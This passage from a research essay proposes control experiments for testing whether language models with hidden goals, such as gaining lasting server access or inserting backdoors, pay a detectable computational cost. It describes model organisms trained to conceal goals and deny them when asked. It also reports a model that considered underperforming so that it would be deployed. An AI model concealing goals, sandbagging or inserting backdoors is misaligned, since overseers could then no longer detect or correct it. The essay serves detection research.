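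Developers could try to strengthen the speed prior by giving models less time or computation, or by making them plan in text that people can read. Carlsmith notes that if the speed disadvantage of hidden goals is much larger than their simplicity advantage, even a modest emphasis on speed might be enough. But some of these measures amount to using less capable models.

Training could also select against a schemer even if its reasoning required no extra computation. Carlsmith compares two equally able people who stack bricks in a desert for a million years, one because he loves the work and the other for money paid at the end. The first may do better because he has developed tastes and habits suited to the work. Finding no overhead would not count against this argument, although Carlsmith considers it speculative and gives it little weight.

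### Slack

Both of Carlsmith's percentages are small, so they affect what training selects only if there is little slack, meaning little room for inefficiency before performance or reward suffers. He concedes that noise from other training choices could outweigh both, in which case the thousandfold difference between them would not matter.

The common method of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) shows how a penalty can fail to remove a cost. The model writes several answers to the same question, and training compares each one's reward with the group's average. With a penalty *β* per token, a simple reward for answer *i* is

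*r*(*i*) = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − *β* × length(*i*),

and the strength with which training reinforces the answer is

*A*(*i*) = (*r*(*i*) − average *r*) / standard deviation of *r*.

Suppose every answer begins with the same 50 tokens of reasoning about a hidden goal. Each reward and the average both fall by 50*β*, so *A*(*i*) doesn't change. The penalty has no effect on the passage because every answer in the group contains it.

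If the model leaves out the passage once in 1,000 answers, and each group has 16 answers, only about 1.6% of groups contain an answer without it. In those groups, if all the answers are correct and their lengths vary by about 1,000 tokens, leaving out 50 tokens improves an answer's score by about 0.05 standard deviations. Training could still act on this difference over many updates. If the passage's length varies, training could also shorten it gradually, which would reduce the overhead without removing the goal.

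### Why reasoning models have not visibly schemed

The 2025 post *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* makes a prediction about such a case. It concerns R1, a reasoning model from DeepSeek, and especially R1-Zero, a version whose training put no pressure on its written reasoning to look harmless. These models know a lot about AI training and can reason for long enough to think about taking over. Yet according to the post, their reasoning in ordinary training environments shows no trace of scheming.

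A strong speed prior could explain this, but the post doubts that speed costs matter for R1-Zero. It predicts that if a model began reinforcement learning with a short passage of scheming at the start of its reasoning, a comparable amount of training would not remove it, even with a mild length penalty. The reasons it gives are slack and GRPO's poor exploration of alternatives. The post gives this prediction a 75% chance of being right, though its author is often more confident in the general claim than in the outcome of a particular experiment. The prediction is about whether existing scheming would survive, so it could be right even if training rarely produced scheming in the first place.

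The post offers other explanations for the absence of scheming:

- Most of what a reasoning model knows comes from pre-training on human text, in which people who work hard on mathematics problems are seldom secretly plotting. The author estimates that a few megabytes of transcripts are enough to turn a pre-trained model into a reasoning model, compared with terabytes of weights from pre-training.
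- The same weights produce short answers, short reasoning and long reasoning. A model that behaves well when it has little room to think will probably have a similar character when it has more.
- Reinforcement learning mainly teaches better ways to solve problems. The author guesses that R1 was already trying as hard as it could after ten of roughly 10,000 training steps, leaving little pressure to acquire a new motive.
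- Current models can't easily guess how training will score them, so reasoning about the scoring may be a less efficient way to earn reward than learning the task.

Because short and long reasoning are linked, a speed prior could help prevent hidden goals even if it had no direct effect on long reasoning. Short answers leave little room for extra reasoning, so pressure on them could shape the model's character, and that character could carry over to long answers, which have plenty of room.

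Together, these considerations lowered the author's estimate of the chance of scheming from about 25% to about 15% for the first AIs able to speed up alignment research tenfold. Little of that change depends on hidden goals needing extra computation, so finding no overhead would hardly affect the estimate.

A commenter involved in a 2025 study of OpenAI models disputed the evidence. During reinforcement learning for capabilities, one of those models had begun to reason explicitly and at great length about how its work would be scored, and its reasoning had become harder to read. The commenter thought R1 showed no scheming because it had no hidden long-term goal, since developers did not yet often train models on long tasks. If so, R1's lack of scheming is not evidence that training removes hidden goals, through a speed prior or otherwise.

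The post's author replied that many of the examples came from environments that encouraged rule-breaking, and agreed to limit the claim to ordinary training environments. The commenter pointed out that the model had no assigned goal or role in one test. There, it found documents stating that good performance would block its deployment, and considered underperforming. The author accepted this as a closer analogy to scheming but thought it justified only a small change of view.

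Long reasoning about scoring may have remained after training because it helped the model earn reward. If so, even a strong speed prior could have left it in place, and its presence would not show that speed priors are weak. A clearer test would use reasoning that takes up tokens but does not improve the score.

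## Control conditions that tell the explanations apart

A null result from one pair of models fits all five explanations, but they predict different results when researchers change the measure, the training, the prompts or the network itself. Eight control conditions make such changes. In the examples below, both models come from the same starting network, but only one has a hidden goal, which is to gain lasting access to company servers.

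### A harmless side task of known length

A positive control adds a computation of known size to check that the measure can detect it. Here, researchers train goal-free models to do a harmless side task along with their main work, then lengthen the side task one serial step at a time until the measure detects it 80% of the time. That length is the measurement floor. If the floor is three steps, a null result is good evidence against an overhead as large as Carlsmith's ten-step decision, but if it is forty steps, a null result is almost no evidence either way.

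Chains of made-up names would suit this purpose, because a model can't know the answer in advance and a researcher can add any number of steps. In one test in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026), Lutu becomes Nogu, Nogu becomes Yomubu, and so on for five steps. In other tests in the same paper, models silently do a side task, such as remembering three words, counting how often "the" appears or multiplying 34 by 26, and have to give the result at the end of their answer.

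A model that reports the result of a side task only at the end may not do the task until then, just as Shkolnikov's models made no secret choice until someone asked about it. To prevent this, researchers could make the main answer depend on the side task in rare cases. The model would follow a chain of names on every prompt and write "N/A" if the chain ended at one particular name. Otherwise, it would answer normally, and researchers would measure only those prompts. The model has to follow the chain before it starts each answer, even though the answer rarely changes, much as a scheming model has to keep checking for an opportunity.

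The side task also makes the prompt longer, which can affect a measure by itself. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) controlled for this in an experiment where two models counted items in a sequence while handling a second task. In one control, the second task was as long as the real ones, but the prompt already contained its answer. In another, the model only had to read. Under both controls, the longest sequence the models could count stayed between 0.90 and 1.03 times its usual length. When Claude Sonnet 5 had to follow a chain of pointers instead, its limit fell to 0.67 times the usual length, with nearly the same value in all five runs, even though it always followed the chain correctly. Following the chain must therefore have interfered with the counting.

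The number of sequential steps in a task does not determine how many layers a network uses for it. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) trained models on questions that require several lookups in a row, and found that they did the lookups in successive layers and used more layers for longer chains. However, it also proved, for a restricted type of attention, that the product of the network's layer count, width, numerical precision and number of attention heads must grow in proportion to the number of lookups. A wider network might therefore need fewer layers, and some sets of questions allow shortcuts.

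The side task may also use a different kind of reasoning from the goal. A measure that detects chains of names could miss reasoning about whether a reviewer is suspicious, since Han and colleagues found little overlap between the neurons for formal and social reasoning. A second side task about what characters in a story believe would help check whether the measure detects social reasoning.

The depth readings of Hu and colleagues and Csordás and colleagues hardly changed with difficulty, so they would probably not detect the side task. Curth and colleagues' causal patching is more promising.

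### A sham-trained model

A sham-trained model should get the same amount and format of extra training as the model organism, but without the goal. If the model organism trained on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the goal, the sham-trained model could train on the same user messages with ordinary answers throughout. If documents taught the goal, the sham-trained model could train on the same number of documents about an assistant without that goal.

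Comparing the sham-trained model with the starting network measures the effect of extra training, and comparing it with the model organism measures the effect of the hidden goal. Researchers who compare the model organism only with its starting network can miss a real overhead. Suppose extra training makes tokens settle half a layer earlier and the goal makes them settle half a layer later. The organism then matches the starting network, and the overhead appears only in the comparison with the sham-trained model.

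Ordinary answers may be easier to learn than the behaviour that reveals a goal, so the sham training may change the network less. Researchers could add a second sham-trained model with an unusual habit that serves no goal, such as ending every code comment with a rhyme. If they mix unrelated text into the model organism's training data, as *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* recommends, the sham-trained models need the same mixture.

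*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) supports such a comparison. It proposes checking every interpretability finding against null models, such as networks with random weights, partly trained networks or data with shuffled labels. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a dead salmon seemed to respond to photographs until the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run.

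A network with random weights can't do the main task, so a difference between it and a model with a hidden goal would prove little about the goal. Sham-trained models are a stricter comparison. With six models that have the goal and six that don't, researchers can recalculate the difference for each of the 924 ways to divide the twelve models into two groups of six. If the true division gives the largest difference, the one-sided *p*-value is 1/924, or about 0.1%.

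The choice of control can change the conclusion. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) tested whether particular directions in three small models carried information about a cue. It argues that comparing the cue's direction with a random one of similar geometry isn't enough, and treats shuffled labels as the decisive control. In one model, the cue's direction seemed necessary in ten tests, but control directions also had an effect in three to five of them, depending on the random seed.

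### The same goal held openly

To isolate concealment, researchers can train a third model that has the same goal but states it when asked. The comparisons then divide the overhead in two:

pursuit = computation with the open goal − computation without the goal

concealment = computation with the hidden goal − computation with the open goal.

This assumes that concealing a goal doesn't change how the model pursues it. Most of the concealment should occur when someone asks about the goal or about suspicious behaviour, so the test prompts need to include such questions. A routine request to fix code doesn't call for either model to disclose anything.

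*Spilling the Beans* (2025) comes close to providing this control. It gave GPT-4.1 a hidden objective in the prompt, such as getting a certain link into a conversation, and instructed the model not to disclose it. Fine-tuning the model to report its objectives made it admit them more often, with no significant change in how often it achieved them. This suggests that researchers can make a model open about a goal without weakening its pursuit of it. They would need an equivalence test before relying on that, because the lack of a significant change is itself a null result.

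A model may also express an open goal more strongly than a hidden one. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) found that model organisms differed much less in how strongly they expressed a trained quirk after concealment training. The paper suggests that one training method had made its models over-express the quirk. If a model with an open goal mentions servers in every answer and the concealing model doesn't, the open one could do more computation, and concealment would appear to reduce computation. Researchers should therefore check that both models act on the goal equally often before comparing their computation.

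### Predicting the agent without being it

If a hidden goal reuses computation the model already does, most of the computation behind the goal may be predicting what an agent with that goal would do. Researchers could train a model to make this prediction silently on every prompt while behaving like an ordinary assistant. As in the side task, the prediction could change the answer in rare cases. For example, the model could write "N/A" whenever it predicts the agent would insert a backdoor.

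If the measure can detect a side task about as long as this prediction, but detects no added computation when the model makes the prediction, then the ordinary model was probably already doing most of the computation the prediction requires. That would support the shared machinery explanation. If the prediction does add detectable computation but the hidden goal didn't, the model organism may not be reasoning about its goal at the tokens researchers measured, or at all.

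Predicting an agent and acting as that agent can be hard to separate. In an exploratory test, Shkolnikov told models that the trading system Alpha was fictional and that they would receive their own score, which sometimes conflicted with Alpha's interests. The models' own score affected their preference for concealment more than Alpha's gains did (6 percentage points versus 1 in Gemma, and 11 versus 3 in Qwen). Since Alpha's gains still had some effect, a model meant only to predict an agent might partly adopt its goal. Researchers would have to check that the predicting model doesn't seek server access itself.

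Researchers would also have to check that the model makes the prediction they asked for. A control can fail, as the instruction to disregard the truth did for Morales and colleagues.

### Measuring every token and swapping the cache

Overhead concentrated at a few tokens should show up as a spike in a token-by-token comparison. Researchers would run both models on identical text, record the settling depth at every position, and look for positions where the model with the goal consistently settles later. With 1,000 positions and a 5% threshold, about 50 would stand out by chance, so researchers can use half of the prompts to find candidate positions and the other half to test them.

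Swapping the cache then shows whether later behaviour depends on what the model stored there.

1. Run both models on a prompt that normally leads the model with the goal to act on it.
2. At the candidate positions, replace that model's stored keys and values with those of its goal-free twin.
3. Let the model continue and record whether it still acts on the goal.
4. Repeat the swap at an equal number of other positions.

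If only the swap at the candidate positions stops the model from acting on its goal, those positions probably held the conclusion. The swap shows that the model uses the stored information, but not how much computation produced it, so researchers also need the spike.

Published experiments use parts of this design. Brauer and colleagues transplanted caches between different problems in the same model. *KV-Cache Patching* (2026) uses cache patching to trace how and where fine-tuned behaviours arise. *Weight Patching* describes a cross-model version, in which researchers give a specialised model and its base model the same input and copy internal states from the first into the second. Csordás and colleagues used a method that doesn't require a twin model. They replaced a token's state at one layer with an average state and measured how much the answer changed, which shows how long the network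 depends on information from that token.

*Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) combines the layers of a base model and a further-trained version to test whether late changes depend on earlier ones. Adapted to a hidden goal, with *F*(early, late) for the probability of inserting a backdoor, the calculation is

dependence = [*F*(goal, goal) − *F*(goal, twin)] − [*F*(twin, goal) − *F*(twin, twin)].

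Suppose the four probabilities are, in order, 60%, 10%, 15% and 5%. The late layers of the model with the goal raise the probability by 50 points when they follow its own early layers, but by only 10 when they follow the twin's. The dependence is 40 points, so most of the late layers' effect depends on something the early layers have computed.

*Same Targets, Different Computation* cites evidence that such swaps, known as patching, can give false results if they create states the network would never normally produce, if researchers choose a poor measure of the outcome, or if they activate pathways that are usually dormant. In one set of controls in *What Would Falsify It?*, the swaps changed the internal state less than half as much as the real swap did, which could explain why they had almost no effect. Researchers should therefore choose control positions where the two models' caches differ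 about as much as they do at the position of the real swap.

Traces of narrow fine-tuning can also cause spikes, so researchers should repeat the comparison with a sham-trained model that has a similar trace.

### Situations that require reasoning from the goal

Testing a model organism in new situations can show whether it reasons from its goal or has only a learned response, provided the two would lead to different actions. An example is a situation where a backdoor would get the model replaced.

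Smith and colleagues describe the logic of such tests as a triad of beliefs, desires and actions, where knowing two often lets us predict the third. To infer a model's goal from its actions, researchers therefore need to know what it believes about the situation. But the prompt that creates the situation can also change those beliefs. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, it held to that identity so firmly that they thought its beliefs about itself had really changed. A model could likewise treat a new scenario about servers as fiction, or believe that it already has permanent access.

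Researchers should ask questions to check that the model understands the consequences, because Shkolnikov's models did not reliably register the payoffs. Researchers also need to look at the probability the model gives each action, not just one sampled answer. When Shkolnikov's sampling rule allowed a false answer, about one sampled answer in five was false, sometimes even though the model gave the true answer a higher probability.

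A wrong action has at least three possible causes. The model may have only a learned response, it may have stored an old conclusion in its weights, or it may be pursuing the goal but reasoning badly. Testing whether the model can choose the best action for a fictional agent with the same goal would help rule out bad reasoning. Measuring computation in the new situations would also help. If the model acts correctly and an overhead appears only there, it was probably relying on stored conclusions in familiar situations.

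### Reduced depth or capacity

Spare capacity can hide an overhead, so another approach is to remove layers, a few at a time, from both the model with the hidden goal and its twin without it. After each removal, researchers would test how well both models do the main task and whether the first still acts on the goal. If the model with the goal gets worse at the task sooner than its twin, the goal was using capacity the task needed. Within that model, a goal that depends only on a simple trigger should keep working after a demanding task has started to fail. If the goal and the task rely on the same components, they should fail together.

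The main task needs to be one where removing layers hurts performance. Csordás and colleagues cite evidence that models tolerate skipping a layer or swapping neighbouring ones, except at the beginning and end of the network. They worked mostly on mathematics because performance on it drops most after such changes. If a model is answering simple factual questions, removing layers might not affect its performance until most of the network is gone.

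Researchers can also increase the load without changing the network. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026), models had to follow a formatting instruction while solving problems, and the two tasks interfered with each other. DeepSeek's accuracy on a broad test of knowledge fell from 77.8% to 68.4%. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 93% of single mathematics problems without the instruction, but only 27% when it had to solve three in a row and follow the instruction. The instruction may have caused only part of that drop, because the number of problems also changed.

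The same experiment shows why testing a single load isn't enough. As the number of problems grew, two of the three models first followed the formatting instruction more often, then less. Llama's rate rose from 81.9% to 84.4%, then fell to 70.4%.

A hidden goal might also fail early because fine-tuning installed it recently and from few examples, leaving it fragile, and not because it needs much computation. If the second sham-trained model's rhyming comments disappear after the same number of layers as the goal, fragility is the more likely cause. If the goal fails at about the same point as a ten-step chain in the models trained on the side task, it may need a similar depth.

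### Training with different penalties

Testing speed priors requires changing how the model is trained. Researchers would continue training copies of the same model organism on ordinary tasks, with no compute penalty for one copy, a mild penalty for another and stronger penalties for the rest, then record whether the goal persists in each. The penalty can apply to the number of tokens in written reasoning. Within a forward pass, researchers could reward the model for reaching its prediction at an earlier layer.

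The run without a speed penalty matters because further training alone can erase a fine-tuned goal. Strong penalties can also make a model worse at everything, including pursuing its goal, so researchers should compare runs with similar scores on the main task. They would also apply each penalty strength to sham-trained models, whose habit takes no extra computation. If that habit disappears as quickly as the hidden goal, the penalty isn't removing the goal because of its overhead.

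If a goal survives a strong penalty, it may never have needed much computation, or training may have compressed that computation without removing the goal. Measuring the overhead at intervals during training would help distinguish these explanations. For a length penalty, the starting model should include its passage about the goal in only about half its answers, so that training can reinforce the answers without it.

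### What each explanation predicts

Each column of the table lists the results expected if only that column's explanation is true. For weak speed priors, that means the goal has a real overhead, but wasted computation in both models makes the readings too variable to reveal it. A dagger (†) marks a result that at least one other explanation in the same row also predicts.

| Condition | Cost too small | Spread over tokens or paid in training | Shared machinery | Unrepresentative test model | Weak speed priors |
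|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side task of known length | Only long tasks detected† | Short tasks detected† | Short tasks detected† | Short tasks detected† | Only long tasks detected† |
| Sham-trained model | No difference† | No difference† | No difference† | No difference† | No difference†, with wide variation between runs |
| Goal held openly | No clear difference† | Difference at tokens where someone asks about the goal | No clear difference† | No clear difference† | No clear difference† |
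| Prediction without pursuit | No clear rise† | Clear rise† | No clear rise† | Clear rise† | No clear rise† |
| Every token, with cache swaps | No spike† | Spike at a few tokens, where a swap stops the goal | No spike† | No spike† | No spike† |
| New situations | Right behaviour† | Right† if cached, wrong† if stored in the weights | Right behaviour† | Wrong behaviour† | Right behaviour† |
| Reduced depth or capacity | Task fails slightly sooner than in the twin | Goal outlasts task† if stored in the weights | Goal and task fail together | Goal outlasts task† | Neither fails until much is gone |
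| Different compute penalties | Goal weakens only under heavy penalties | Goal persists† | Goal persists† | Goal persists† | Goal persists without a penalty and weakens with one |

No single control condition separates all five explanations. An overhead too small to measure and a weak speed prior give almost the same results until researchers reduce the network's capacity or change the penalties. Shared machinery and an overhead too small to measure both predict that silent prediction adds no clear computation, but the side task separates them by showing whether the measure could have detected added computation.

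The two explanations that are hardest to tell apart are that the test model is unrepresentative and that the model has stored its conclusion in its weights. In both cases, the model can behave wrongly in new situations and keep its goal after the main task ends. Testing saved copies of the model from earlier in training could help, since they should show an overhead only if the model once reasoned its way to the conclusion.

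Several explanations can be true at once. A model's hidden goal might use mostly shared machinery, the remaining reasoning might happen at a token nobody measured, and training might never have penalised computation. Confirming one explanation therefore doesn't rule out the others, and fixing one problem may still leave a null result.

### How much the results should change our beliefs

A calculation with assumed numbers shows how the evidence adds up. Start with six equally likely hypotheses: the five explanations and a detectable overhead. Suppose the experiment has 80% power, so it gives a null result 20% of the time if the overhead is detectable, and 95% of the time under each of the five explanations. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a detectable overhead after a null result is

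0.2 / (0.2 + 5 × 0.95) = 0.2 / 4.95 ≈ 4%.

The probability of each of the five explanations rises to 0.95 / 4.95, or about 19%. The null result makes a detectable overhead unlikely, but leaves the five explanations equally probable.

Researchers then measure every token. Suppose the chance of a localised spike is 0.8 if the cost is spread across tokens and 0.05 under every other hypothesis. If a spike appears, the probability of spreading is

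(0.192 × 0.8) / (0.192 × 0.8 + 0.808 × 0.05) ≈ 79%.

| Hypothesis | At the start | After a null result | Then a spike | Or no spike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable overhead | 16.7% | 4.0% | 1.0% | 4.8% |
| Spread across tokens | 16.7% | 19.2% | 79.2% | 4.8% |
| Each of the other four | 16.7% | 19.2% | 4.9% | 22.6% |

The result depends heavily on how often spikes appear for other reasons. If traces of fine-tuning raised the chance of such a spike from 0.05 to 0.3, seeing a spike would increase the probability of spreading to only about 39%. The token-by-token comparison therefore needs a sham-trained model.

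The other four explanations fall to about 5% each only because the calculation assumes that only one hypothesis can be true. If the explanations were independent, each with a 19% chance of being true, the same spike would still raise spreading to 79% but leave the others at 19%. For example, finding that a model reasons at an unexpected token is little evidence about whether training penalises that reasoning.

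### The order of work

Researchers should test the measure and the model organism first, because the later conditions mean little if either fails. With 10% power instead of 80%, the null result in the example would have lowered the probability of a detectable overhead only from 16.7% to 15.9%. Swapping caches or training more models would then be a poor use of resources. If the organism has only a learned response, researchers can't learn anything about strategic concealment by comparing its open and concealed versions.

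1. Run the side task, and choose a measure that detects chains about as long as the reasoning researchers expect from the goal.
2. Check the model organism. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes three criteria: the model reliably shows the intended behaviour, keeps its general abilities, and produces text and internal states without obvious signs of artificial training. According to its review, the auditing game by Marks and colleagues reported only how often the model showed the target behaviour. A hidden goal also needs evidence of concealment and of reasoning from the goal, so the new situations belong at this stage. *Did you lie?* (2026) trained 13 model organisms that discuss their hidden behaviour in their written reasoning but deny it when asked, and left out one variant that did not lie consistently enough.
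3. Train the sham-trained models and repeat the main comparison with enough models to include the variation between training runs.
4. If the result is still null, measure every token and swap caches. This needs no further training.
5. Train the predicting model and the model with the open goal, to find out which part of the reasoning might add computation and whether ordinary models already do it.
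6. Remove layers from the existing models, including those trained on the side task.
7. Vary the compute penalty last, because it is the most expensive step. Four penalty levels, two kinds of model and six runs of each would take 48 training runs.

If an early check fails, researchers should fix the problem and repeat the main comparison before going on. A more sensitive measure or a better model organism might show an overhead, leaving no null result to explain.
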